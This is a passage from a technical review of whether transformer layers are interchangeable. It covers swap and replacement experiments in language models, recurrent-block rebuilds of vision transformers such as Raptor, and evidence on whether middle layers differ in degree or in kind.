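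| 1 | 1 | 0.35 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.80 | 1.03 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 5 | 1.16 | 1.24 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 7 | 1.44 | 1.36 | – |

(Elsewhere the paper gives 0.37 for neighbours in Qwen3-8B, apparently for the same measurement.) In the small models, swapping two layers three or more places apart typically did more damage than replacing one with the other. This contradicts the paper's statement that the swap distance never exceeded the replacement distance. Calvo González and colleagues likewise found that shuffling consecutive layers was less risky than shuffling layers further apart.

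The small models also provide evidence against position encoding as the explanation for the difference between GPT-2 and Qwen3-8B. GPT-2 adds absolute positions to the stream once, at the start. Qwen, Llama and Pythia use rotary positions, which rotate vectors in every attention part. If rotary positions caused the gap, only the small model that uses them should show it, but both do. When Garcia switched off the rotation in Qwen3-8B, the model's output changed a great deal, but the average ratio for 12 neighbouring pairs only fell from 0.30 to 0.26.

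Training widens the gap between the two distances. Garcia subtracted the swap distance from the replacement distance for each of the 23 pairs of neighbouring layers in two Pythia models, at five points in training. The average difference grew from 0.035 to 0.263 in Pythia 410M and from 0.034 to 0.403 in Pythia 1.4B. A few pairs account for much of the increase. At the end of training, the median difference in the larger model was only 0.067, but one pair near the edge of the stack had a difference of 2.36.

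Part of the growth probably occurs because layers come to affect the output more. In an untrained network, no rearrangement changes the output much, so both distances start low and the difference between them must be small. In *Persistent Depth Ordering amid Shifting Block-Bypass Responses in Language Model Pretraining*, Tao, Cheng and Xie (2026) found that the average update in Pythia 160M grew from 0.39 to 0.59 times the size of the state between steps 14,000 and 143,000. Longer updates make $b - a$ longer too. Responses also grow. Kim and Lim found that before training, or at the earliest checkpoint available, responses were only 30% to 43% as long as the second layer's update.

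The ratio between the distances is a better test of whether training makes swaps milder relative to replacements, and it leads to a different conclusion. In two 24-layer models that Garcia trained from scratch, the average ratio over the pairs tested rose between steps 5,000 and 30,000, from 0.38 to 0.83 in one model and from 0.46 to 0.68 in the other. The effects of swaps became more like those of replacements, although both models were small and briefly trained.

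### What "interchangeable" can mean

Well before these measurements, Zhao, Pascual and colleagues (2021), in *Of Non-Linearity and Commutativity in BERT*, swapped neighbouring layers in a 12-layer BERT model they had fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Accuracy fell by only about 2% on average, from 80.1%. They concluded from this that the layers are very similar to each other and that BERT tends towards using the same weights in every layer.

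Their other results fit the two-layer calculation better. When they replaced the whole stack with any one of its layers run 12 times, accuracy fell to chance, although further fine-tuning recovered much of it. They also trained small image classifiers and swapped neighbouring layers. Accuracy immediately fell to chance in the plain version, and adding normalization didn't help, but the version with skip connections lost almost nothing. Skip connections keep both layers' updates in the sum, whatever the layers compute.

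A low replacement distance seems to be better evidence than a low swap distance that two layers have the same function, but it can also come from short updates. If the updates $a$ and $b$ from layers A and B are both short, $b - a$ is short too, even if they point in unrelated directions. To rule this out, replacing B with a copy of A has to cause less error than skipping B. Ignoring how layers respond to changed inputs, skipping B causes an error of length $\|b\|$, and the copy causes an error of length $\|a - b\|$. For updates of equal length, the copy is better only if their cosine similarity is above 0.5. Patrawala and colleagues found an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 between neighbouring layers' updates in most of the model families they tested.

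Garcia's results for layers 4 and 5 of GPT-2 Medium, the closest pair in that model by replacement distance, can be used to compare replacing a layer with skipping it. The intact model's perplexity is 19.19. Skipping layer 5 raised it to 20.17, and replacing layer 5 with a copy of layer 4 raised it to 20.45. Skipping layer 4 gave 20.26, and replacing it with a copy of layer 5 gave 20.25. Even for this pair, a copy was essentially no better than skipping the layer. The distance is low because the model loses little when either layer is removed.

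The middle layers can reasonably be called interchangeable only in the sense that swapping neighbouring ones reduces performance only slightly. It doesn't follow that one can replace another. Sun and colleagues conclude more cautiously that the middle layers have "some degree of uniformity (but not redundancy)".

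## Rebuilding vision transformers from a few reused blocks

Replacing the neighbours of Llama 2's centre layer with copies of it ruined the model, but training had fitted that layer to only one position. A new layer trained to fill many positions might still be able to take the place of several layers. Most research on this uses vision transformers, which cut an image into small square patches and treat each patch as a token. They usually add a class token that collects information about the whole image. The layers then work much as in a language model, except that every token can attend to every other.

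In *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in ViTs*, Jacobs, Fel and colleagues (2025) rebuilt a 12-layer version of DINOv2, a widely used vision model, from a few blocks, each a newly trained layer that runs several times in a row. On ImageNet, a test of sorting photos into 1,000 categories, the rebuilt model kept 96% of the original's accuracy with two blocks and 98% with three.

### The block-recurrent hypothesis

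Jacobs and colleagues first measured the cosine similarity between each token's states at every pair of layers. In a range of vision transformers, the resulting similarity matrix divided into a few phases, or contiguous runs of layers with similar states. Jacobs and colleagues accept that similar states don't guarantee similar functions, so they made a stronger claim that they could test by building a model.

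Let $f_\ell(x)$ be the states of all tokens after layer $\ell$ for an image $x$. According to the block-recurrent hypothesis, there are $k$ blocks $B_1, \dots, B_k$, far fewer than the layers they replace, and repeat counts $n_1, \dots, n_k$ that add up to $\ell$, such that

$$\mathbb{E}_x \left\| f_\ell(x) - \bigl(B_k^{(n_k)} \circ \dots \circ B_1^{(n_1)}\bigr)(x) \right\|_F \le \varepsilon$$

The notation $B_1^{(n_1)}$ means running block $B_1$ $n_1$ times in a row, and the blocks run in order from $B_1$ to $B_k$. The double bars denote the distance between the two sets of states. Because the condition applies at every depth $\ell$, the rebuilt model has to match the original's intermediate states to within $\varepsilon$, using the same amount of computation. Any model satisfies the condition if $\varepsilon$ is large enough, so the strength of the claim depends on how small $\varepsilon$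 can be for a given number of blocks.

An algorithm finds the phase boundaries by cutting the stack into $k$ contiguous phases so that the sum of the phases' scores is as high as possible. A phase's score is the average similarity over all pairs of its layers, including each layer with itself. Suppose a model has four layers, with a similarity of 0.9 between layers 1 and 2 and between layers 3 and 4, and 0.5 between all other pairs. Cutting it in the middle gives two phases that score 0.95 each, or 1.90 in total. Cutting after layer 1 gives 1 + 0.76 = 1.76, so the algorithm chooses the middle cut. With $k = 2$, it split DINOv2 into layers 1 to 7 and layers 8 to 12. With $k = 3$, it added a cut after layer 10, and with $k = 4$, another after layer 4.

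To check whether these boundaries matter, Jacobs and colleagues rebuilt a vision transformer that had scored 90.7% on CIFAR-100, a set of small photos in 100 categories. With the chosen boundaries, two blocks came close to the original's accuracy. The chosen boundaries often beat the average of ten random sets by more than one standard deviation. The similarity matrix therefore helps indicate which layers a single block can imitate.

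### How Raptor learns every intermediate state

Jacobs and colleagues call the rebuilt model Raptor. They train it with a loss that adds up the differences between its states and the original model's after every layer, not just at the final output.

Each Raptor block first trains separately on its own phase for 20 passes through the data. This training begins as a mixture of teacher forcing, in which the block always receives the original model's state and predicts the next one, and autoregressive training, in which it receives its own previous output, as it will when the finished model runs. The mixture becomes fully autoregressive over the first five passes. The blocks then train together for another 20 passes, entirely on their own outputs.

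With teacher forcing alone, the three-block model scored 3.9% on ImageNet. Adding autoregressive training raised this to 72.7%. A block trained only on correct states evidently can't handle its own small errors, which build up from one run to the next. Training the blocks together afterward added another 5.7 percentage points.

Giving each block the number of the layer it is imitating added another 2.5 points. A small network turns this number into multipliers for the attention update, the feed-forward update and the resulting state. So a Raptor block doesn't strictly meet the hypothesis's requirement that it be the same function at every step, although nearly all its weights stay the same.

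### What Raptor keeps and loses

To test the finished model, Jacobs and colleagues froze it and trained only a linear readout for each task. ADE20k tests segmentation, which means labelling every part of an image, and NYUv2 tests how well the model estimates the distance to objects.

| Model | ImageNet accuracy | ADE20k score | NYUv2 error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raptor, two blocks | 81.2% | 39.6 | 0.648 |
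| Raptor, three blocks | 83.0% | 43.0 | 0.618 |
| Raptor, four blocks | 83.2% | 43.6 | 0.607 |
| DINOv2, small version | 80.9% | 44.6 | 0.600 |
| DINOv2, original | 84.5% | 47.5 | 0.578 |

(The abstract in the conference listing, *Block Recurrent Dynamics in Vision Transformers*, gives 94% of the original's ImageNet accuracy for two blocks instead of 96%.)

Raptor does less well on segmentation and estimating distance, which depend on detailed information about each patch. With two blocks, it keeps only 83% of the original model's segmentation score. Even with four blocks, it does worse than the small version of DINOv2 on both tasks.

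Matching accuracy also doesn't show that the two models compute their answers in the same way. They could make mistakes on different images or react differently to a skipped layer. The cosine similarity between Raptor's states and the original's was mostly above 0.7, but 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, so the match may be loose in places. A component common to all states could also make the match look closer than it is.

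A good fit can occur without training. Jacobs and colleagues found that Raptor reproduced the states of untrained vision transformers better than those of trained ones. Removing the skip connections from an untrained model made the fit only slightly worse. They conclude that the pattern comes partly from the architecture and partly from training.

Jacobs and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-100 with stochastic depth, a standard technique that randomly leaves out layers during training. The more often they dropped layers, the more similar the states became across depth and the better Raptor could reproduce them. (They excluded drop rates of 70% and above, at which training became erratic.) The increased similarity makes sense because a layer whose predecessor is often missing has to learn to use states from further back.

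### Replacing frozen layers within a phase

Jacobs and colleagues also replaced one, two or three layers of the original, frozen DINOv2 model with another of its layers and measured ImageNet accuracy without further training. Accuracy stayed high when the replacement came from the same phase and collapsed when it came from a different one. They conclude that layers within a phase are functionally interchangeable.

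This is the study's most direct evidence that existing layers can replace one another, but it has two weaknesses. Layers in the same phase are usually closer together, so distance may explain part of the difference. A better comparison would use pairs the same distance apart, some within a phase and some across a boundary. The test should also compare replacing a layer with skipping it, since a copy may work no better than no layer at all, as in GPT-2 Medium.

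### Why a trained block can work where frozen copies fail

In the toy model from earlier, one new layer run twice can replace two different layers. Layer A adds 1 to the second entry, and layer B adds the second entry to the third. The new layer raises the second entry to 1 if it is lower, and adds that entry's *old* value to the third. Starting from (1, 0, 0), the first run gives (1, 1, 0) and the second gives (1, 1, 1), just as A and then B would.

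The new layer is the same on both runs, but it does what A did on the first and what B did on the second because the state has changed in between. Nothing in A's training would make a frozen copy stop adding to the second entry, since A ran only once in training. The near-total failure of teacher forcing suggests that even a layer fitted to every step of a phase must also be trained on its own outputs. Sun and colleagues' centre layer was trained in neither way, so its failure is compatible with Raptor's success.

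The example also shows that Raptor's success doesn't prove that the original layers perform the same function, since one layer can imitate both A and B even though they do different things. A large enough layer could imitate almost any sequence of layers. Raptor's result is more informative because each block is about the size of one original layer and replaces up to seven.

Reusing a block throughout a phase is better evidence for a shared space within that phase. The block reads all the states in its phase with the same weights, which would be difficult if the directions changed meaning from layer to layer. But it could still rely on different directions early and late in the phase, so this isn't proof.

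A phase may not need repetition. In *A Smaller Transformer in Your Transformer*, Tomar, Aasan and colleagues (2026) call recurrence an "overly specific interpretation" of the similarity pattern, because a series of small updates could produce the same pattern without repeating any function. They trained one new layer per phase to map the phase's starting state to its final state in a single run.

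With DINOv2's 12 layers divided into six phases, this single-run model scored 84.2% on ImageNet using half the computation, compared with 84.0% for a six-block Raptor and 84.6% for the original. With five phases, Raptor scored higher, at 83.4% compared with 82.4%. Raptor also did better on segmentation with six blocks, scoring 44.2 to the single-run model's 42.9, although both were well below the original's 47.3. Repeating blocks therefore seems to add little to classification when phases are short, but to help more when phases are longer or the task needs detailed information about patches.

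Depth may matter more in language models. *Folding Language Models into Themselves* compares two compressed versions of Qwen3-4B, trained on the same 20 billion tokens. The folded model runs each of its 18 blocks twice, while the shorter model keeps 19 of the original 36 layers and runs each once. The folded model averaged 59.0% on seven mostly commonsense tests and the shorter model 57.0%, but on GSM8K's math problems the folded model scored 71.8% and the shorter model 1.7%. The shorter model often found the right value and then repeated itself without stating an answer, so not all of the gap comes from failed arithmetic.

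Qwen3-4B may be unusually easy to compress like this. The updates of the two layers merged into each block had an average cosine similarity of 0.43, whereas Patrawala and colleagues found roughly −0.2 in most model families. However, the layers' weights are not alike. The difference between two neighbouring layers' weights is larger than either layer's weights, as it would be for unrelated weights of similar size. *Block Recursive Transformers for Structured Parameter Sharing* (Marques, Cho and colleagues, 2026) found that, in language models trained from scratch, repeating short groups of layers in turn worked better than looping one long stack.

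### Training a single block from the start

Byra, Olszowiec and colleagues (2026) went further in *Investigating Single-Block Recurrence in Vision Transformers for Image Recognition*, training vision transformers from scratch with a single layer reused throughout the stack. They compared these with ordinary models that ran for the same number of steps.

| Entries per token vector | Steps | One shared layer | Separate layers |
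|---|---|---|---|
| 384 | 12 | 68.1% | 78.2% |
| 768 | 12 | 77.9% | 78.9% |
| 1,024 | 24 | 80.5% | 80.8% |

The wide models lost very little ImageNet accuracy, even though the middle one has only a tenth as many parameters as its ordinary counterpart. The narrow model lost a lot. Adding steps or attention heads (the separate averages that the attention part computes) didn't close the gap, but using more distinct layers did. Six layers that each ran twice reached 78.1%, almost the same as 12 separate ones.

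Giving the shared layer a learned signal that identified the current step raised the middle model's accuracy only from 77.9% to 78.0%. The changing state was apparently enough for the layer to do different work at different steps. To test this, Byra and colleagues split the layer's weight matrices into components and removed those that mattered least. With 60% of the components removed from one attention matrix, accuracy was about 54% when they chose the components separately for each step, but only about 23% when they removed the same ones at every step.

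Bulat, Ouali and Tzimiropoulos (2026), in *One Block, Multiple Depths*, found a larger drop in score from sharing. At a width of 768, one plain shared layer scored 76.4%, compared with 82.8% for separate layers. The two studies seem to differ mainly because Bulat and colleagues' training method produced a much better model with separate layers. Their shared model scored only slightly below Byra and colleagues'.

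To recover the lost accuracy, they kept one attention part for all steps but gave the model four feed-forward parts. At each step, the model averages the weights of the four parts, in proportions that depend only on depth, and uses the result as a single feed-forward part. This raised accuracy to 83.0% with 73% fewer parameters than the ordinary model. Averaging the weights of separate layers had failed in Llama 2, but here they trained the four parts together to be averaged.

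Bulat and colleagues also trained this kind of model to imitate DINOv2, using only DINOv2's final states as targets. The model reached 83.5% on ImageNet with four feed-forward parts and 83.9% with eight, close to the original's 84.5%. Each part that became dominant was dominant over one contiguous range of steps, much like Raptor's phases, although the training didn't specify those ranges. Reassigning the four parts to different ranges made the final states less similar to DINOv2's in all 23 alternative arrangements. Early and late steps can therefore share an attention part, but they seem to need different feed-forward weights.

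## Whether middle layers differ in degree or in kind

The middle layers of language models may have a lot in common and still serve different functions, as the early and late steps of Bulat and colleagues' image model do.

If middle layers differ only in degree, they all make the same sort of small adjustment, and a deeper model makes more adjustments, each of them smaller. The layers could all push the state towards the same answer while making different errors, which would partly cancel out. Copies of one layer would repeat the same error, so this view is consistent with the failure of copies in Llama 2. It also explains why models tolerate missing and reordered layers.

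If the middle layers differ in kind, they form stages with different functions. Some layers might compute a word's meaning in context, and later ones might use that meaning to predict the next word. Swapping neighbouring layers could still do little harm, because most neighbours belong to the same stage. But the later stage would depend on the results of the earlier one.

### Many similar steps

In *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) make the best case for a difference in degree. They measured the angle by which each layer of Pythia 410M turns a token's state. The first and last layers turn it by almost 90 degrees. For 99.6% of tokens, the middle layers each turn it by roughly 26 degrees. The other 0.4% hardly change in the middle and seem to be mainly the first tokens of documents. Almost no tokens stopped changing early, which counts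 against the idea that the layers build increasingly abstract features, because easy tokens should then stop changing before harder ones.

In Pythia models, the average angle by which each middle layer turns the state is roughly inversely proportional to the number of layers, so each middle layer turns the state about half as far in a model with twice as many layers.

Liu and colleagues also looked at how depth affects the loss. They fitted a formula to about 200 data points from the Chinchilla models, which DeepMind trained to study the effects of scale. With $m$ for the number of entries per token vector, $L$ for the number of layers and $D$ for the amount of training data, the result was

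$$\mathcal{L} \approx \frac{a}{m^{0.98}} + \frac{b}{L^{1.2}} + \frac{c}{D^{0.30}} + \mathcal{L}_0$$

The part of the loss that comes from limited depth roughly halves when the number of layers doubles, though the exponent for depth has an uncertainty of 0.3. Averaging across layers would have this effect. If $L$ layers make independent errors of typical size $\sigma$, the error of their average is about $\sigma/\sqrt{L}$. Near its minimum, the loss grows with the square of the error, so this part of the loss scales as $\sigma^2/L$.

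Loss could fall as a power of depth because layers take successive steps along a smooth path, or because they act like an ensemble whose errors average out. To tell these explanations apart, Liu and colleagues trained small residual networks to imitate one with 128 layers. When all 128 layers had the same weights, which produces a smooth path, the exponent began near 1 and rose to about 3 with enough training. When the layers had unrelated weights, the exponent was about 1. In Pythia, the updates from neighbouring layers are also only weakly correlated, unlike steps along a smooth path. Liu and colleagues conclude that language models use most of their layers much like an ensemble.

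Angles are limited evidence here because they measure how much a layer changes the state, not what it changes. A layer that works out what a pronoun refers to and one that picks the next word could both turn the state by 26 degrees. Also, if layers were pushing towards the same answer, their updates should point partly in the same direction, but Patrawala and colleagues found that neighbouring updates slightly oppose each other in most model families.

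### Four proposed stages

Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, propose that the layers form four stages with different functions. They deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones, then measured the effect on a million tokens of varied text. The study began with GPT-2, Pythia and Phi, and later grew to 16 models in five families. According to the 2025 NeurIPS version, the models kept 72% to 95% of their original accuracy in predicting the next token. That range can't include the first layer, since deleting or swapping it was catastrophic in every model.

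Swapping two neighbouring middle layers did less harm than deleting one. Each deletion was matched to a swap. For example, swapping layers 3 and 4 gives the order 1-2-4-3-5, and the matching deletion gives 1-2-4-5. The only difference is whether layer 3 runs late or not at all, so a layer that runs one place late must still contribute something useful. Lad and colleagues suggest that the order of some operations doesn't matter. But a swap can do little harm even if the two layers do different jobs, because both layers' updates are still added to the residual stream.

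The first proposed stage, detokenization, combines tokens into words and names. Early layers attend mostly to nearby tokens, and this preference weakens with depth. In layer 2 of Pythia 2.8B, one attention head moves information to the last token of words that the tokenizer has split into four. Csordás and colleagues object that less attention to the previous five tokens could mean that later layers attend to tokens further back, or to more tokens. That would weaken the case for a separate stage but not the evidence that early layers combine tokens into words.

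The second stage is feature engineering, in which layers build up information about what the text means. Lad and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the states at each layer to tell whether a word, such as "bank", has the same meaning in two sentences. Its accuracy rose through the early layers, peaked near the middle and then fell. They also used the logit lens to get a prediction from each layer, by applying the final output matrix to the intermediate state as if no layers remained. These predictions were still very uncertain in the middle layers, so information about meaning is available before the model turns it into a prediction.

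That happens in the third stage, prediction ensembling. From about the model's midpoint, logit-lens predictions become more certain and move closer to the final ones. Prediction neurons, which are feed-forward neurons that raise the probability of particular tokens, become common and are densest at about 85% of the model's depth. In one test, a classifier that combined several of these neurons predicted whether the next token ends in "-ing" better than a classifier based on any one of them. It sometimes beat the model itself, though it only had to answer that question, while the model had to choose among all tokens.

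In the last stage, residual sharpening, the model rules out unlikely tokens. Suppression neurons, which lower the probability of particular tokens, outnumber prediction neurons in the last few layers, and the feed-forward updates are largest there. However, *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) found that when models answered questions about family relationships, their predictions generally became less certain again in the final layers. These layers may therefore do more than sharpen predictions.

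Detokenization and sharpening happen mostly near the ends of the stack, where nobody disputes that layers are special. For the middle layers, the relevant change is from building features to making predictions. Lad and colleagues give more direct evidence of this change in an appendix. They swapped neighbouring layers in Pythia 1.4B and GPT-2 XL and compared what each layer added to the residual stream before and after the swap.

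When a layer in the first half of the model was swapped with the one before it, its feed-forward part produced an update closer to the displaced layer's usual update than to its own. In the second half, feed-forward parts produced much the same updates as before the swap, and these were nearly perpendicular to their neighbours' updates. Neighbouring layers therefore seem to have overlapping roles in the first half and more specialized ones in the second. The contrast may be modest, because the appendix reports that the updates from all parts stay fairly similar to their usual ones after a swap.

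Lad and colleagues warn that the boundaries between stages are approximate, that several stages can overlap within one layer, and that individual tokens may follow different paths. Even in the Phi models, where prediction and suppression neurons are most common, prediction neurons make up only about 15% of a layer's neurons and suppression neurons about 25%. Curth and colleagues cite another study that identifies three stages instead of four. It may be more accurate to say that layers do a mix of jobs that shifts with depth. Neighbouring layers would then differ mainly in degree, while layers far apart would differ in kind.

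### The two halves of Llama 3.1 70B

The evidence from Csordás and colleagues fits such a mixture. They studied mainly Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, and first measured the size of each update relative to the residual stream.

The residual stream usually grows longer with depth because each layer adds to it. An update a fifth as long as the stream lengthens it by 2% if the two are perpendicular, lengthens it by 8% if their cosine similarity is 0.3, and shortens it by 4% if their cosine similarity is −0.3. In an untrained model, later updates are short compared with the stream. Training could compensate by enlarging the weights of later layers, but weight decay, a standard technique that keeps weights small, discourages this.

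In Llama 3.1 70B, the stream also grew faster than the updates. But the updates' size relative to the stream was fairly steady in the first half of the layers, then dropped sharply near the middle, especially in the attention parts. Accumulation alone wouldn't cause such a sharp drop. If all updates were perpendicular and equally long, their relative size after $l$ layers would be about $1/\sqrt{l}$, which declines gradually from 0.22 at layer 20 to 0.16 at layer 40 and 0.13 at layer 60.

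The change from erasing to strengthening the current state comes at the same depth, although an early run of layers also strengthens it. But the cosine similarity between update and stream measures only the part of the update that lies along the stream. At a value of 0.2, the perpendicular part is 98% as long as the whole update. Csordás and colleagues acknowledge that a layer could write new features while it erases or strengthens old ones, and this measure would not detect the new ones.

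Researchers skipped one layer at a time and measured how much every later layer's update changed, to find out which layers build on which. Layers in the second half had much less influence on later updates than those in the first half, but skipping them changed the model's predictions about as much as skipping first-half layers did.

Another version of the experiment skipped a layer only for the tokens up to a random position and measured the effect on later tokens. Skipping a layer in the second half had almost no effect on those tokens, except for a few layers at the very top. Later tokens apparently make little use of what the second-half layers compute, which suggests that these layers mainly refine the prediction for the current token. Logit lens results support this, because the lens's predictions start to approach the final ones at around the same depth.

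Most of these results come from only ten GSM8K problems. Csordás and colleagues recorded the largest effect on any token across those problems, because some layers might matter only occasionally. The small effects in the second half of the model are more convincing because no token showed a large one, but ten math problems can't represent everything a model does.

Llama 3.1 8B and 405B showed the same pattern, but the Qwen 3 models showed it less clearly. In the 14B version, the relative size of updates stayed more stable in later layers. The 32B version uses all its layers, and the later layers matter more than the early ones. Up to about layer 40, its layers hardly build on each other's results from earlier tokens. A single layer then seems to gather most of this information at once. So not all transformers change at the midpoint, although Qwen 3 32B also has layers that clearly do different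 things.

### How late layers can matter without affecting each other

Skipping a late layer changes the prediction but hardly changes what the later layers compute. This can happen because the output matrix is applied to the sum of all updates, so an update can influence the prediction even if no later layer responds to it.

Suppose a vector has three entries. The first holds evidence that earlier layers have gathered, the second holds the score for the right answer, and the third holds the score for the wrong answer. The state is (1, 0, 1.5), so the wrong answer is ahead. Layer C adds the first entry to the second, and layer D subtracts the first entry from the third.

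| Layers that run | Final state | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| C and D, in either order | (1, 1, 0.5) | Right |
| C only | (1, 1, 1.5) | Wrong |
| D only | (1, 0, 0.5) | Wrong |

Layers can work independently and in any order, yet still differ in kind. Suppose two layers, C and D, don't use each other's output, so skipping C doesn't change D's update. The model still needs both to get the right answer. C promotes the right answer and D suppresses the wrong one, so their functions differ, much like those of prediction and suppression neurons.

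In the earlier approximation, the response $J_j u_i$ of layer $j$ to layer $i$ is close to zero, while the direct contribution $u_i$ still matters. C and D can work only if the evidence is in an entry that both can read, so they still need a shared space even though they are independent of each other.

### Deeper models spread out similar work

Csordás and colleagues also tested whether a deeper model does anything that a shallower one doesn't. They compared Qwen2.5 1.5B, which has 28 layers, with Qwen2.5 14B, which has 48. For every pair of layers, they trained a linear map to predict the large model's state from the small model's. The predictions were best between layers at about the same relative depth, such as halfway through each model. They conclude that the larger model spreads the same kind of computation over more layers.

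Linear maps from the small model to the large one work best between layers at the same relative depth. This supports the degree view, because the added layers seem to make smaller steps of the same kind. But if the middle layers all did the same thing to the same kind of state, any middle layer of the small model should predict any middle layer of the large one about equally well. The match at equal relative depth therefore means that states change systematically from layer to layer. Together with the differences between the halves of Llama, this suggests that a deeper model spreads the same stages over more layers, and that those stages still differ from one another. The evidence comes from one pair of models, because training the 1,344 maps took a lot of computation, and a linear map could miss new computation that affects only a small part of the state.

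Csordás and colleagues found that, across 132 models on a public leaderboard, deeper models scored better even after accounting for width. Extra layers can evidently improve results by taking smaller steps, without adding new kinds of computation.

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, extended this work to Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They define effective depth as the point where a model stops building features and starts refining its prediction, and they locate it in three ways: where the updates change from erasing to strengthening the stream, where the KL divergence between the logit-lens prediction and the final one drops below half its maximum, and where the top five tokens of the two predictions begin to overlap by more than 30%. The table shows each point as a share of total depth for the instruction-tuned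 models on GSM8K.

| Model | Layers | Erasing to strengthening | KL divergence halved | Top five tokens overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 28 | 75% | 82% | 86% |
| 7B | 28 | 75% | 93% | 96% |
| 14B | 48 | 69% | 88% | 96% |
| 32B | 64 | 73% | 92% | 95% |

By any one measure, the share of layers devoted to refinement changes little with model size, as expected if larger models stretch out the same stages. But the measures differ on where refinement begins. In the 32B model, it takes up the last 27% of the layers by the first measure and only the last 5% by the third. None of them puts the change at the midpoint, where it falls in Llama 3.1 70B. Hu and colleagues admit that the logit-lens measures are somewhat unstable. In one 28-layer reasoning model, the KL measure puts the start of refinement at layer 1 on GSM8K and at layer 24 on harder contest problems. These numbers can't show how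 many layers a model could do without.

### Do harder questions use more layers?

If later layers build on the results of earlier ones, questions that need more steps might also need more layers. Csordás and colleagues looked for this in math problems of increasing difficulty and in questions that chain together several facts, with 20 examples per level. They calculated a depth score, the average layer number weighted by how strongly each layer affects later tokens:

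$$d = \frac{\sum_l l \, e_l}{\sum_l e_l}$$

Here $e_l$ is the size of layer $l$'s effect. If only layers 10 and 30 had any effect, and layer 30's was three times layer 10's, the score would be 25. The score didn't rise with difficulty or with the number of facts.

They also replaced one token's state at one layer with an average state that carries no specific information, to see up to which layer the model still needed that token. In an arithmetic problem, all the tokens mattered until about the middle of Llama 3.1 70B. The numbers for later steps didn't stay important into later layers than the other numbers, which they would have if the model worked through the problem layer by layer.

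Hu and colleagues likewise found that models didn't consistently use more layers per token as problems went from common-sense questions to school math to contest problems. Models trained further to write long chains of reasoning didn't use more either. They probably reason better because they write more steps, and each new token gives them another pass through all the layers.

Curth and colleagues partly dispute these findings. They used short stories about families in which the number of steps needed to work out a relationship is known exactly. For example, if Michael has a son called John and John has a sister called Elizabeth, it takes two steps to work out that Elizabeth is Michael's daughter. They used 100 test stories for each number of steps from two to ten. Every answer was a single token, so the model had to find it in one pass.

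In most of the smaller models, the right answer began to emerge at the same layer for short and long chains. In Llama 3.1 8B, Phi-4-Reasoning and two 7B Qwen models, it began to emerge several layers earlier for short chains than for long ones. Curth and colleagues call this limited evidence that models adapt their use of depth. They suspect that Hu and colleagues missed the effect by averaging over many tokens. That is plausible, because a written solution contains many easy tokens, and a model that writes out its steps doesn't need to do them all in one pass.

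Training can strengthen the effect. Curth and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 of these stories, and answers to harder stories then emerged in later layers. But these models lost their general language ability and did worse on stories with 11 to 15 steps. When the researchers trained only small additions to the attention weights, the models kept their language ability and handled longer stories, but their answers emerged at about the same depth regardless of difficulty. Both kinds of fine-tuned model used more layers to combine information from different tokens when the chain was longer.

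The two groups' results are compatible if models can do successive steps in successive layers but do so only to a limited extent after ordinary training. Csordás and colleagues also saw later steps use deeper layers in small models they trained from scratch on arithmetic, although they judged this from a few examples.

### A low effective depth doesn't mean unused layers

Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, use the same term for something else. Their measure is based on CKA, which compares how two layers arrange the same inputs. The formula is equivalent to

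$$D_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\text{average CKA over all pairs of layers}}$$

where the average counts each pair in both orders and includes each layer paired with itself. If all the states were completely unrelated, the result would equal the number of layers. If they were all alike, it would be 1. In models with at least 7 billion parameters, the values were between 1.15 and 2.30, even though these models have 32 to 64 layers.

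A $D_{\text{eff}}$ below 2 follows mostly from each layer adding its update to the previous state, so it doesn't show that the model could manage with two layers. Suppose every layer writes something entirely new, with updates that are equally large and uncorrelated. The CKA between the states after layers $i$ and $j$ is then $i/j$ for $i < j$, because the earlier state makes up that share of the later one's variance. Averaging over all pairs gives $D_{\text{eff}} = 2L/(L+1)$, which is 1.94 for 32 layers and always below 2.

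Fifteen of the 16 models scored below this value, mostly by 20% to 44%. Correlations between the layers' updates explained the gap, while differences in the size of the updates did not. Some layers therefore write related updates, as expected if the layers differ in degree. But the correlations alone would have produced even lower scores, so the real states are more varied than the average similarity between updates suggests.

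The pattern also appears in protein models, whose tokens usually stand for amino acids instead of pieces of words. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) examined 26 of these models and found that a subset of layers often did most of the useful computation, while the rest mainly made small refinements.

### Computation that needs several layers

Kim and Lim provide evidence against the idea that layers make nearly independent refinements. Besides measuring how one layer responds to its neighbour, they isolated what a group of up to six consecutive layers computes only when all of them run. For two layers, they take the result of both, subtract the result of each one alone, and add back the starting state. In the original toy model, this gives

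$$(1,1,1) - (1,1,0) - (1,0,0) + (1,0,0) = (0,0,1)$$

The remainder is the 1 in the third entry, which B can copy there only after A has run. For larger groups, the same method also removes everything attributable to the smaller groups within them.

This joint part grew during training in all seven models. In Pythia 6.9B, the part that needs three layers grew from 0.11 to 0.54 times the length of the last layer's update, and the part that needs six grew from 0.02 to 1.40 times. A part can be longer than the update because it combines the layer's outputs for several different inputs. In Amber 7B, the six-layer part reached only 0.37 times the update's length.

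Kim and Lim then subtracted the joint part from the stream and ran the rest of the model. For three layers of Pythia 6.9B, this multiplied perplexity by 809, while subtracting a random vector of the same length only doubled it. Removing the joint part did more damage in all 35 comparisons, though in Amber the difference was often small. A random vector is a weak control, because most random directions have little to do with what the model uses. Still, the damage shows that models depend on results that several layers produce together, so averaging over independent layers can't be the whole explanation.

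The joint part varies in strength across layers. In Pythia 410M, it became concentrated in the early middle layers, which agrees with the finding that layers in the first half of Llama build on each other more than those in the second. If this holds more widely, layer order should matter more in the early middle than in the late middle. Garcia's swaps in Qwen3-8B fit that prediction, since the 18 least harmful all involved neighbouring layers between 15 and 30 of 36. Those layers may be easy to reorder because they mostly read what earlier layers have produced, not because they all do the same thing.

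## Running a block of middle layers twice

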